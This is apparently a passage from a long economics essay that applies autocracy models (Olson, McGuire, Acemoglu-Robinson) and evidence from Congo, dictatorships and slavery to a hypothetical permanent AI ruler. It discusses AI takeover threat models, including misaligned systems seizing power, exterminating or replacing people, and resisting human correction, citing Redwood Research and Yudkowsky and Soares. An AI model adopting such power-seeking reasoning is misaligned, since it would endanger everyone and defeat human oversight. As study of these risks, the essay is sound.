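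Replacement is also hard to undo, which gives a careful ruler reason to wait. Suppose the ruler in the example thinks the machines are equally likely to yield 80 or 40 a period, an average of 60, and its discount factor is 0.96. Replacing people now is worth 1,300 to it, slightly more than the 1,250 it would get by taxing them forever. But if it could learn the true yield by waiting one period, it could tax people in the meantime and replace them only if the yield was 80, a plan worth about 1,514. A ruler unsure of its machines would therefore keep its subjects a little longer, and it could find out the yield by replacing the people in a single province.

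## How the answer depends on what the ruler values

Olson's autocrat and Thompson's superintelligence value their subjects only for what they can collect from them, so the subjects' safety depends on how much taxes and machines would yield. But a ruler might want other things, and that can change whether it spares its subjects even when the yields stay the same.

### Wanting resources for something else

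Thompson's paperclip maker wants as much as it can get, because each extra paperclip is worth as much to it as the last. A ruler with a limited aim might want a surplus of only 20 a period from the economy in the earlier invented examples, where an autocrat who spends 25 on public goods can net at most 25. Two tax rates would leave it with that surplus, one at about 34 per cent and the other at about 66 per cent, because revenue falls on both sides of its peak. People would keep about 87 under the lower rate and about 23 under the higher one. A ruler that wanted nothing but its 20 would have no reason to prefer either rate, so even a slight liking for people would make it choose the lower.

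A ruler with a limited aim could still end up collecting as much as the paperclip maker does. If it wants to be certain of its 20, it has reason to build up reserves against breakdowns and bad harvests, and no reserve makes it completely certain.

### Wanting power

In McGuire and Olson's equations, it makes no difference what the ruler does with his surplus. An autocrat who buys tanks sets the same tax rate and builds the same roads as one who buys palaces, if each wants the largest surplus he can get. So a ruler that gains power by having more resources treats people much as the paperclip maker does. Olson did think, though, that autocrats' appetites for armies, prestige and territory did more harm than their palaces.

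That changes when people's prosperity puts the ruler's position at risk. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, asked why some rulers obstruct growth that would give them more to tax. In each period of their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology or a better institution, which costs nothing and raises output. The citizens then decide whether to remove him, which costs them an amount that varies by chance. Crucially, the model assumes that economic change tends to lower this cost. It may enrich rivals, who can then fund a challenge, or stir up unrest in places the ruler isn't watching. He would like the extra output, but he gets it only while he stays in power, so he may block the change. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the *political replacement effect*, where "replacement" means a rival replacing the ruler.

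Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler collects 50 a period and has a 1 per cent chance of losing power in each period, which is his *tenure risk*. A new technology would raise his income to 60 and his tenure risk to 5 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, refusing the technology is worth 50/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 459, and accepting it is worth 60/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 414, so he refuses. If nobody could ever remove him, accepting would be worth 600 and refusing 500, so he would accept. The ruler's patience is bad for his subjects here, because a patient ruler has more to lose from a shorter reign. A less patient ruler, with a discount factor of 0.5, would accept the technology despite the higher risk.

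Rulers in the model block growth when they face little competition but still feel threatened. Rulers with strong competitors allow change because they would probably lose power without it, and Acemoglu and Robinson find that highly entrenched rulers allow it because they have nothing to fear.

They use this result to interpret the uneven spread of industry in the nineteenth century. On an index that sets Britain's manufacturing output per person in 1900 at 100, Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 115 in 1913, and Germany from 8 to 85. Russia rose only from 6 to 20 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32. They argue that the landed aristocracy in Britain and Germany was secure enough to accept industry, even though industry hurt land values in Britain. The Russian and Austro-Hungarian monarchies feared for their position. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austro-Hungarian state came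 to see railways as carriers of revolution. Russia's rulers resisted industry until they lost the Crimean War, and the social unrest that followed industrialization culminated in the revolution of 1905. This history is consistent with the model but does not test it, because the countries differed in much besides how safe their rulers felt, and the comparison does not measure that safety separately.

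An AI ruler that nobody could threaten would have no reason of this kind to keep people poor. Without the assumption that change makes a ruler easier to remove, Acemoglu and Robinson write, "there would never be any blocking". In one of their illustrations, a ruler with a fixed army puts his troops in the regions he knows are dangerous. New technology changes which regions are dangerous, so he must spread his troops evenly, and an uprising is more likely to succeed. With 100 garrisons and two dangerous regions out of ten, he can put 50 garrisons in each dangerous region if he knows which they are, but only 10 in each region if he doesn't. An AI system that could see unrest forming anywhere would not have to spread its forces this way, so it might feel safer than a human ruler.

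A ruler that was only fairly secure would be more dangerous to its subjects. It might allow better ploughs but forbid computers, or it might do much worse. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that an AI system without complete dominance could improve its chance of keeping power by exterminating most people.

The secure ruler in the model lets output grow because he collects part of it, but this does not guarantee that his subjects get much of the rest. A ruler might also enjoy standing far above its subjects, and so dislike their prosperity even when it posed no threat. Such a ruler would need people to dominate, a role machines couldn't fill, but it would gain nothing by making them comfortable.

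### Caring about people

A single number can represent both goodwill and ill will towards people. Let w be the ruler's *welfare weight*, which is how much it values a unit of its subjects' income compared with a unit of its own. At w = 0 it is Olson's autocrat, and at w = 1 it values their income as much as its own. People keep (1 − t)r(t)Y(G) after tax, so the ruler now chooses t and G to maximize

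t r(t) Y(G) − G + w(1 − t) r(t) Y(G)

which rearranges to

[w + (1 − w)t] r(t) Y(G) − G

The expression in square brackets is McGuire's formula for a ruling group's share, S = F + (1 − F)t, with w in place of F, the fraction of market income the group earns. A ruler that puts a weight of one quarter on people's income therefore chooses the same tax rate and public goods as a selfish majority that earns a quarter of that income.

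With the straight-line loss from taxation, r(t) = 1 − t, the ruler chooses the rate that makes [w + (1 − w)t](1 − t) as large as possible. A slightly higher rate adds (1 − w)(1 − t) to this and takes away w + (1 − w)t. Setting the two equal gives

t = (1 − 2w)/(2 − 2w)

| Welfare weight (invented economy) | Tax rate | Public goods | Left with the people | Ruler's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 (resents their income) | 2/3 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
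| 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 25.5 | 51.5 | 24.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 30.9 | 68.6 | 24.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 44.4 | 118.5 | 14.8 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 56.25 | 168.75 | 0 |

A ruler that gives its subjects' income one third the weight of its own takes nothing for itself and governs exactly as the consensual society does. The resentful ruler in the top row taxes beyond the revenue-maximizing rate, giving up 6.5 of its own surplus to make its subjects 35 poorer.

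Even a small weight on people's income helps them more than one might expect, because heavy taxes waste so much. A ruler that values their income at w times its own stops raising the tax rate when the last dollar it collects costs them 1/w dollars. In the third row, where w is a hundredth, the ruler gives up less than 0.01 and its subjects gain 1.5.

If taxes are the ruler's only income, raising the weight above a third changes nothing, because the ruler already spends everything it collects on public goods. A ruler with income from its own machines could spend more than it collects. At a weight of one half, it would charge no tax and pay for 100 of public goods out of its own income, and people would produce and keep 400. It would stop at 100 because the next dollar of public goods would add less than two dollars to people's income, and it values each of those dollars at 50 cents.

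McGuire and Olson described every actual government as a weighted sum of a selfish dictatorship and an ideal democracy. The welfare weight w fits that description exactly, because the ruler's objective is (1 − w) times the selfish autocrat's surplus plus w times what the whole society has left after paying for public goods.

The two models give the same numbers for different reasons. A majority restrains itself to protect its own market earnings, whatever it thinks of its neighbours, while a caring ruler restrains itself only because of its values. But the majority protects outsiders only if it can't tax them separately, whereas a ruler that cared equally about everyone would gain nothing by treating one group as a colony. If it cared about only some people, the others would be in the position of McGuire's colony.

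### Efficient taxes and the next unit of resources

The protection in the table comes from the waste that taxes cause, so it disappears when the ruler uses a tax that wastes nothing, such as a demand for fixed sums. Each dollar the ruler takes then costs people one dollar. A ruler with a weight of 0.9 counts that loss as 90 cents, less than the dollar it gains, so it keeps taking until people are left with subsistence. In the earlier example, they keep 40 whether the weight is 0 or 0.9. The same degree of concern therefore protects people less as the ruler learns to tax with less waste.

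This result assumes that the ruler's ten-thousandth unit of resources is worth as much to it as its first. That may be true of a paperclip maker, but people don't value money that way, and an AI ruler might not either. Suppose that when the ruler has x units for its own use, the next one is worth 40/x to it. The next unit is then worth a half when it has 80 and a tenth when it has 400. The ruler keeps resources for itself until 40/x falls to w and leaves the rest to people.

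In the fixed-sum economy, 400 remains after the ruler has paid for public goods. A ruler with a weight of one quarter keeps 160 and leaves people 240. One with a weight of a tenth wants all 400 and leaves them only the 40 they need to live. But if an invention doubles potential output, 1,600 remains, and the ruler with the weight of a tenth keeps 400 and leaves people 1,200. Growth helps people here because it gives the ruler nearly everything it wants. If the ruler's own use of resources never lost value, people would still have only 40.

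The outcome is less generous if the ruler also cares less about each further unit of people's income as they get richer. If the value of each side's next unit is inversely proportional to what that side already has, a ruler with a weight of one quarter always splits the resources four to one in its own favor. People get 80 units out of 400, or 320 out of 1,600.

Concern for people also affects the choice between taxing them and using their land for machines. In the earlier example, taxes brought the ruler 50 a period and machines would have brought it 60. Suppose that people produce 100 and keep the other 50, to which the ruler gives a weight of w. Sparing them is then worth 50 + 50w a period, which is at least 60 if w is at least 0.2, leaving aside the cost of conversion. If the ruler also lowered its tax rate to the level it would prefer given its concern, a weight of one sixth would be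 enough. Including the cost of conversion also lowers the required weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an outlay of 200 is equivalent to 2 a period, so a weight of 0.16 would be enough at the original tax rate.

As machines improve, the value a ruler must place on people's income to be willing to keep them rises quickly. If machines yielded 100 a period, the ruler would have to value people's income as much as its own, and if they yielded 150, twice as much. This shows a weakness in the welfare weight as a measure of concern, because it counts people's income but gives no separate value to their being alive. Somebody who cared about people in the ordinary sense would not get rid of them because machines produced more.

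### Whether slight concern would be enough

A ruler might instead value people's survival in itself. It would then have to consider only whether it had enough resources to keep them alive. This is the most hopeful argument for people under a ruler that has no use for their work, because a ruler with a whole solar system or more to draw on could keep them alive very easily.

Redwood Research estimates how much misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, would lose by sparing people after seizing effectively all power. If the systems didn't care about people and nobody else gave them a reason to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less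 than a year. The systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even an extremely small concern for people could be enough for them to keep people alive.

A commenter on the notes illustrates what such a concern might look like with an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses for its own purposes. It would gain only ten points by giving a star to people. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as many as it would gain from using eight million stars, so it slows its expansion to spare them. It never gives them a star, because it would always gain more by using the star for its own purposes.

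The argument from slight concern needs the ruler to be extremely patient. According to Redwood Research, slight concern for people could fail to protect them if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it valued. A ruler that discounted the future by only 1 per cent a year, which is patient by Thompson's standard, would lose about 0.08 per cent of the value of everything to come if it postponed all of it by a month, more than 800 times that limit. Greater patience would make a ruler with slight concern more willing to wait while it found somewhere to put people, but it would also make a ruler with no concern more willing to accept the losses from replacing them.

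Slight concern for people could also fail to protect them if several AI systems were racing each other and couldn't agree to slow down, since any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. A system might also never get round to protecting them. Human organizations almost never do a good job on small, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, because somebody still has to organize the effort. An AI system managing a huge industrial expansion might do better.

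The notes give an 85 per cent chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough, so the chance that a slight motive exists and would be enough is about 70 per cent. They also give a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive. After adding deaths during the takeover itself and the chance that the systems actively want to kill people, the author estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The commenter accepts the form of the argument but puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and neither this figure nor the author's 85 per cent is based on data.

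People who expect an AI ruler to have some concern for its subjects often reason from human beings, who spend a little on protecting animals that can do nothing for them. AI systems learn from human writing and from training that rewards helpfulness, so they might acquire a similar concern. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that picking up preferences from whatever one happens to encounter is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal life. They also think that a system may behave well 95 per cent of the time in training for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to share resources with people once it had far more options. Researchers can measure which preferences today's models express, but on this view those measurements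 would not settle how the same systems would rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper objection also applies to the welfare weight. The weight measures how much a ruler cares, on the assumption that it cares about the right thing, which is people having income to spend as they like. They argue that a superintelligence with some humanlike preferences would not simply have all of ours at a low weight. Its preferences would also affect one another. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might want to change us too.

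Even a preference for "free people getting what they want", they argue, can be interpreted in many ways. A ruler might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as examples of how concern can go wrong, not as predictions, and they expect that an AI would never care about people at all.

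The examples do not show how often slight concern would go wrong. A ruler that wanted to help people could describe its plan and ask whether they liked it. Most people would say no to the nematodes, and a ruler with any ordinary interest in their wishes would try something else. In harder cases, people might accept one pleasant change after another and end up in a condition they would have refused at the start.

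### Survival and a good life

In the model, a ruler that valued only its subjects' survival would have no reason to leave them more than subsistence. With efficient taxes, they would keep the same 40 units that a selfish ruler leaves them and gain only protection from replacement. If the ruler valued the survival of the species instead of each person's survival, keeping a few thousand people alive would satisfy it. This is why the chance of extinction can be low even when the expected number of deaths is high.

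The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources are also unattractive. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a very slight motive to spare people might still destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of its resources, a thousandth of the upper estimate for keeping their bodies alive. Preserving the Earth as well would take more than a shelter, though still probably less than a billionth of its resources. Redwood counts it as death if the AI scans people against their will, or rewires their minds so that they approve of it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that in a simulated world that the ruler left alone, the first people to master the system might become its permanent dictators. They would regard even a happy human population in a "terrarium" as a tragedy, because humanity could have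 spread much further.

A ruler could mean well and still make mistakes about what people need. Yudkowsky and Soares think that getting every value right at the start matters much less in practice than whether an AI will let people correct the errors they find. They expect that willingness to be hard to preserve as a system becomes more capable. Subjects of a permanent ruler could tell it it had misunderstood them, but they could not make it change.

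## Whether human rulers who last longer take less

No ruler has been certain to stay for ever, but some have expected to stay much longer than others, and some armed groups have settled among people whom other groups only raided. If Olson was right, bandits should settle where people produce something taxable, and they should plunder more when they expect to lose the place. Olson supported his argument with one warlord's biography and the names of a few royal houses. Economists, including Olson, later tested it on villages and whole countries.

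### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of much of the country's east in the 1990s, and armed groups have governed parts of it since. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, sent surveyors to 239 villages to work out who had controlled each village and its mines in every year from 1995 to 2013, and what they had taxed. The surveyors had to rely on villagers' memories, so they spent a week in each village, training local people who knew its history, interviewing six to eight households in private and comparing the accounts.

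He then looked at what happened when the prices of two minerals rose. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 console set off a rush for coltan, an ore needed to make it. The price rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place for their money. Foreign buyers drove both increases, so nothing an armed group did in a particular village could have caused them.

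Coltan is much harder to hide than gold. A miner can dig up to 50 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out in sacks. A gold miner produces between 0.1 and 10 grams in a day, and miners often swallow the gold to smuggle it to a city.

When coltan became valuable, armed groups took control of coltan mines, mainly near airstrips from which traders could fly the ore out. They guarded the mines and set up customs posts on the paths leading out. When gold became valuable, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. They sold mining permits, taxed the food markets and set up tax offices. Doubling the American coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much places typically differ). Doubling the gold price raised a similar index for the villages by 0.33 standard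 deviations.

So bandits did settle where there was something to tax. One of the groups, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It held a census and issued tax tokens like those of the Belgian colonial state. It also taxed businesses at 10 per cent, a rate that could compete with the government's, much as Thompson would expect of rival rulers.

How a group governed also depended on what output it could observe. In gold villages, groups had to build an administration because they could not tax the gold itself. In coltan villages, they dismantled their tax offices and courts because customs posts brought in money with less effort. Some Congolese preferred the armed groups' courts to the state's because they were cheaper and easier to reach, so the coltan villagers probably lost a useful service. Like the coltan groups, an AI ruler that could observe every kind of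 output would have less need for local institutions.

Settling was also violent, because groups fought over the mines. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, against 25 in gold areas. Olson's comparison of settled and roving bandits leaves out the deaths from fighting over who gets to settle.

### What the villagers gained

Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare by how much cattle they bought, how many weddings they held and how many people moved in. Weddings are expensive there because the groom's side pays a bride price. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled a village than when no armed group did, and 0.32 higher when men from the Congolese army ran it as a private racket. Groups that represented foreign interests brought no clear improvement.

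A village might have attracted bandits because it was already getting richer. To deal with this, Sánchez de la Sierra used the 2003 peace agreement, under which the major groups withdrew because of pressure to end the war. He compared the villages they left with villages that had had no settled group, and estimated that control by a militia had raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, while control by the main foreign-backed group had made no difference.

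He attributes this to the groups' goals. In his model, an armed group cares partly about its revenue and partly about the welfare of the people it governs, and the higher this welfare weight, the more they should benefit. The results fit that prediction, but they do not show that concern for the villagers was the reason. The gains under militias came from large regional militias, which villagers regarded as legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, about as rarely as the foreign groups. Villagers regarded the small village militias as legitimate in 75 per cent of cases, yet these brought no significant gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone or because the sample included few of them. Members of the army also shared the village chief's ethnic group about as rarely as members of the foreign groups did.

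The foreign groups are probably the closest comparison to an AI ruler with no ties to its subjects. They guarded mines about as often as the militias did, but they carried out 60 per cent of the recorded attacks on villages. Their subjects were no better off than people who lived under no armed group.

### A group that lost its villages

These results show where bandits settled, but not whether expecting to stay restrained them. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, tested this with the FDLR, an armed group formed by veterans of the former Rwandan army and of the militias behind the 1994 genocide. It was one of the most brutal groups in the region, but by 2009 it had settled in the chiefdom of Basile, an area of about 3,100 square kilometres. It had tax offices in 83 per cent of the villages it controlled there and courts in 94 per cent, and it rarely raided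 them. Each year it collected about 500 dollars per village in poll tax, a fixed charge per head, and about 83 dollars from pillage. The group had weak ties to the Congolese, so affection is unlikely to explain its restraint.

In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops began an offensive that drove the FDLR into a nearby forest. The army stopped the group from collecting regular taxes but could not guard every village at night. FDLR fighters came back for raids of 30 to 60 minutes, took food, cattle and household goods, and often forced villagers to carry the loot. The share of its former villages that the FDLR pillaged in a year rose from 5 per cent to 34 per cent. After allowing for changes in other villages, Henn and colleagues estimated that the chance of a raid rose by 23 percentage points, from an average of 9 per cent.

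They checked several other explanations. Raids did not rise in villages that the FDLR held elsewhere, so the group had not become more violent everywhere. Attacks by other armed groups did not rise either, and few of the FDLR's attacks seemed intended to punish villagers for helping the army. But the sample included only about 18 villages from the FDLR's territory, nearly all in one chiefdom, so something else that happened there could still have contributed to the rise in raids.

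The offensive shortened the group's expected stay, but it also made taxation impossible, which left raiding as the only way to live off those villages. The increase in raids is therefore weaker evidence for Olson than the calm before it. When the FDLR could both tax and pillage the same people, it mostly taxed them. A former fighter explained the reasoning to the researchers: "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". The group's raids had also become rarer from 2005 as its control grew firmer.

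Whether the FDLR took less while it ruled is less clear. Its raids brought in about 800 dollars a village in 2011, compared with 500 from its earlier poll tax, but it had also collected market, mill, road and mining taxes that the researchers did not value, so the total may not have changed much. The villagers lost their safety from raids and the regular tax that had let them know what they would keep. Even under the FDLR, people in only 22 per cent of its villages thought that whoever provided security did so effectively, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere.

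A later version of the research, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, compares the offensive with negotiation. It found no increase in plunder where the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them, although the negotiations damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebels. The comparison suggests that an attempt to remove an AI ruler that only loosened its control could leave its subjects worse off than no attempt, because the ruler would have a reason to take what it could before losing power.

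### Autocrats' years in power

In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), including Olson, looked for the same pattern among national rulers. They could not observe how long an autocrat expected to rule, so they used how long he had already ruled. They reasoned that an autocrat's power depends on each of his officers expecting the others to obey him, and that this expectation strengthens with every year he rules. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

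Tenure risk on this scale could change what a ruler does. Suppose an autocrat values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's if he is sure to receive it. A new autocrat with a 32 per cent chance of losing power would value it at 0.95 × 0.68, or about 0.65, and an established one with a 5 per cent chance would value it at about 0.90. Thompson's ruler in the earlier example needed a discount factor of 0.67 to prefer taxing 40 in every period to stealing 100 at once, so the new autocrat would steal everything and the established one would tax. Many coup attempts fail, so the real difference is smaller. An AI ruler that was secure from the start would skip the dangerous early years.

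Clague and colleagues used six measures of how safe property and contracts were. Two were ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, covering risks such as expropriation and broken contracts, and a third was bankers' opinion of how likely a government was to default. The others were inflation, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than in cash. People are likely to hold more cash where they fear that someone will seize their deposits.

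In comparisons between autocrats, the longer-serving ones did better on all six measures, although the difference was statistically significant on only three. Within the same countries over time, property became significantly safer on five of the six measures as an autocrat's reign lengthened, but on only one as an elected leader's time in office grew. Among autocrats, the link was strong for those with no effective legislature and mostly disappeared for those with a partly effective one. Olson's theory predicts this, since a ruler's own expectations matter most when nobody else has a say. This part of the evidence should also apply best to an AI ruler with no institutions to check it.

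However, none of the six measures records how much a government takes. A ruler who took half of every harvest on the same day each year, and otherwise kept his word, could score well on all of them. The sample also leaves out most communist countries, where ruling parties lasted a long time and allowed little private property. Democracies that had lasted 25 years did better on four of the six measures than autocrats who had ruled as long, so a ruler's lasting stake protected subjects less well than courts and elections that had lasted the same time.

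### The evidence that long rule makes rulers worse

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014), in *The dictator effect*, find almost the opposite, that long years in office are associated with slower growth, higher inflation and worse institutions, especially in young states and in Africa and the Near East. They argue that this is because dictators find it hard to get honest information and because holding power for a long time changes a person's character.

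The two studies disagree directly about inflation, which Clague and colleagues found to be lower under longer-serving autocrats. One possible reason is that Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of time in power, which gives most weight to the early years. On that scale, the step from two years to ten counts for almost twice as much as the step from ten to twenty-five. Neither study establishes that rulers improve while consolidating their power and get worse in old age, but if they do, a study that gives more weight to the early years could find improvement, while one that gives more weight to long reigns could find decline.

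A ruler's age could matter in a way that fits Olson's theory. An earlier version of *The Dictator Effect*, by van Zanden and Papaioannou, suggests that a long-serving dictator's time horizon shrinks, which in Olson's terms would turn him back into something like a roving bandit. Clague and colleagues think natural death matters less than this implies. They point out that even an 80-year-old American man can expect to live more than five years longer, and that a coup usually threatens an autocrat more than old age does.

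Rulers with heirs offer another test, since they have a reason to care what happens after they die. According to *Property rights in dictatorships*, monarchies protect property better than military regimes and one-party and multiparty autocracies do. The proposed reason is that under hereditary succession everyone at court knows who will hold power next, so fewer people need to grab what they can. This gives some support to Hoppe's claim about hereditary kings, but several of today's ruling monarchies live on oil revenue and can afford to leave private property alone. When Clague and colleagues measured how long a ruling family or party had held power, instead of how long its current leader had, the results were much the same.

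An AI ruler would not grow old, so it would have no final years in which to plunder. It might not undergo the change of character that Papaioannou and van Zanden connect with human psychology. Their point about information could still apply, because people who fear a ruler have reason to tell it what it wants to hear. The ruler's ability to check their reports for itself would matter more than its age.

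*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci 2025) looks beyond growth to wider measures of development. It finds that democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to meet any given standard of what it calls long-term benevolence. Some people have hoped for an unusually good autocrat because growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies. The rapid growth of some autocracies probably came from the regime's self-interest, which fits Olson's argument, but growth does not guarantee wider development for the people under such a regime.

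### Cause and effect

In all the studies of tenure, it is hard to tell whether a ruler governs well because he expects to last or lasts because things are going well. Suppose twenty generals seize power in twenty countries and follow identical policies. Ten of the countries then have good harvests and ten have bad ones, and a bad harvest often leads to a coup. Ten years later, most of the generals still in power will be in the countries that had good harvests, so long rule will be correlated with prosperity even though it did not cause it.

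Clague and colleagues tried to rule this out by allowing for each country's income and by checking whether property rights followed an autocrat's time in power or came before it. They found no clear order. They argue that any remaining error probably works against their hypothesis, because an insecure autocrat often confiscates property to pay the soldiers who keep him in office. If confiscation helps him to last, some of the long-serving autocrats in the data will be the ones who confiscated most.

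They also tried to isolate the part of an autocrat's tenure that his policies could not have affected, by predicting it from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted. These two facts predicted tenure poorly, and the results were mixed. Some autocrats might also last longer and govern better because they are more skilled. To allow for this, Clague and colleagues controlled for each autocrat's final length of rule. Property still tended to become safer as a reign went on, on five of the six measures.

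The political scientist Debs makes a more basic objection, that Olson treats the length of a ruler's reign as independent of his policies. Many modern dictators have lasted for decades while their economies did badly, and the bad economy may have helped some of them last. In one of Debs's models, when a dictator manages the economy well, only competent rivals want his job, so citizens know that any challenger is competent and are willing to support him. A dictator can prevent this by wasting money. Everyone in the government then becomes dissatisfied and wants his job, so citizens can't tell who would govern well, and they don't rise up. Debs also describes work by Besley and Kudamatsu, who found that growth is better where the clique around a dictator can replace him fairly easily, so better growth goes with more frequent changes of leader.

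Both arguments depend on the dictator's fear that another person will replace him. If nobody could, the motive to waste resources would disappear, and so would the motive to block growth in Acemoglu and Robinson's model and the pressure to govern well that Besley and Kudamatsu describe. If some dictators govern well because their supporters might remove them, the record of well-run dictatorships is partly a record of insecure rulers, and it is weak evidence about how a permanent ruler would govern.

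The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided much of the problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is the likely reason. They found that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. The study does not settle whether particular leaders made growth better or worse, or test whether autocrats improve with time, but it shows that a country without checks on its leader depends heavily on who that leader is. A bad human autocrat eventually dies, but the subjects of a permanent AI ruler could not count on a bad reign ending that way.

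### Owners who could buy replacements

Thompson argued that a superintelligence that enslaved people would look after them because it would own what they produced. Caribbean sugar planters had the same reason to look after the people they enslaved. They owned them outright, could sell them or pass them on to their own children, and lost a valuable asset whenever one died.

On most sugar islands in the eighteenth century, more enslaved people nevertheless died than were born, and planters made up the losses by buying captives from Africa. Historians usually estimate that ships landed more than two million Africans in Britain's Caribbean colonies, although merchants sold some on to Spanish America. Fewer than 700,000 enslaved people were living in those colonies when slavery ended there in 1834. In the territory that became the United States, ships landed about 400,000 Africans, and by 1860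 about four million people were enslaved there.

Disease and the exhausting work of growing and boiling sugar explain part of this difference, but some planters also accepted deaths to save money. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and campaigned against the trade, wrote in 1788 about a conversation with a planter in Antigua in 1751. The planter told him that people on the island had calculated that it was cheaper to drive workers until they were worn out and then buy new ones than to treat them well enough to reach old age. Newton was recalling the conversation 37 years later in a pamphlet against the trade, and other planters published advice to feed workers properly because it paid.

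Both kinds of planter could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a worker driven to exhaustion brings his owner 20 a year for 7 years, and a worker treated better brings 15 a year for 20 years. Ignoring interest, the owner's yearly gain from each place in the gang is the worker's yearly yield minus the price of a new captive spread over the years a worker lasts.

| Price of a new captive | Yearly gain from driving workers to exhaustion | Yearly gain from treating them better |
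|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| 54 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

When a worker's price is below about 54, the owner earns more by working people to death. Patience doesn't protect them, since this owner already values income twenty years away as much as income today. He has a lasting stake in the plantation, but not in any particular worker while he can buy another. Like the ruler who clears the land for machines, he is replacing people, but with other people.

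Britain outlawed the slave trade in 1807, and from 1808 planters in its colonies could no longer lawfully buy people from Africa. Some planters had already begun rewarding mothers and midwives and giving pregnant women lighter work as prices rose and abolition became more likely. The enslaved population of Barbados grew in the decades after 1808, but Jamaica's fell from about 350,000 in 1808 to about 310,000 in 1834. Many of the people enslaved in Jamaica had come from Africa as adults and were growing old, and owners who could not buy new workers often moved more of the people they already held, including more women, into the heaviest field work. Losing the supply of replacements gave owners a stronger reason to keep people alive, but on many estates it also gave them a reason to work the survivors harder.

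Slavery in the United States shows that a ruler's stake in people's survival doesn't protect them from other harms. The enslaved population was growing long before the ban on importing enslaved people took effect in 1808, and owners profited from the growth. They therefore had reason to want enslaved children to grow up healthy, but they could still sell them in their teens. In the decades before the Civil War, owners and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton and sugar country further south and west, many of them through sales that broke up families.

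Neither ageing nor the risk of a coup much affected how planters treated enslaved people, so this evidence applies to an AI ruler more easily than the evidence about dictators. Like a planter after 1808, a permanent ruler of all humanity would have no outside population to buy from. But it could build machines instead, and the cost of building them would matter to its subjects as the price of a captive mattered to people on a sugar estate.

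## Whether a permanent AI ruler would be patient, secure and believed

People who call a ruler long-lived may mean that it will exist for a long time, cares about the distant future, is likely to stay in power, or makes promises its subjects can rely on. Human rulers often have one of these qualities without the others. Idi Amin lived for 24 years after he lost power in Uganda, and a young king may prefer a war now to a richer country later. Backups would give an AI ruler a long existence, but Olson's argument also needs the ruler to be patient and secure, and it works best if people believe their property is safe.

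### The confiscation test

Under Olson's rule, a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield while he is in power. If a ruler expects to stay for ever, even a small tax will eventually add up to more than any asset's price. But this gives the ruler reason to leave every asset alone only if it cares enough about taxes it will collect far in the future.

Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year, of which the ruler takes 5, starting a year from now. If the ruler discounts the future at a yearly rate r, all those payments together are worth 5/r to it today. At 5 per cent, that is 100. At 6 per cent it is about 83, so even a ruler that will live for ever seizes the mill. At that rate, everything it would collect after the first fifty years is worth less than 5 to it now.

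Tenure risk has the same effect. If the ruler has a chance h of losing power each year, the payments are worth

5(1 − h)/(r + h)

A ruler that values next year as much as this one, but has an 8 per cent chance of losing power each year, puts their value at 57.5 and seizes the mill.

| Discount rate | Yearly chance of losing power | Value of the tax today | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 250 | leaves the mill |
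| 6% | 0 | 83 | seizes it |
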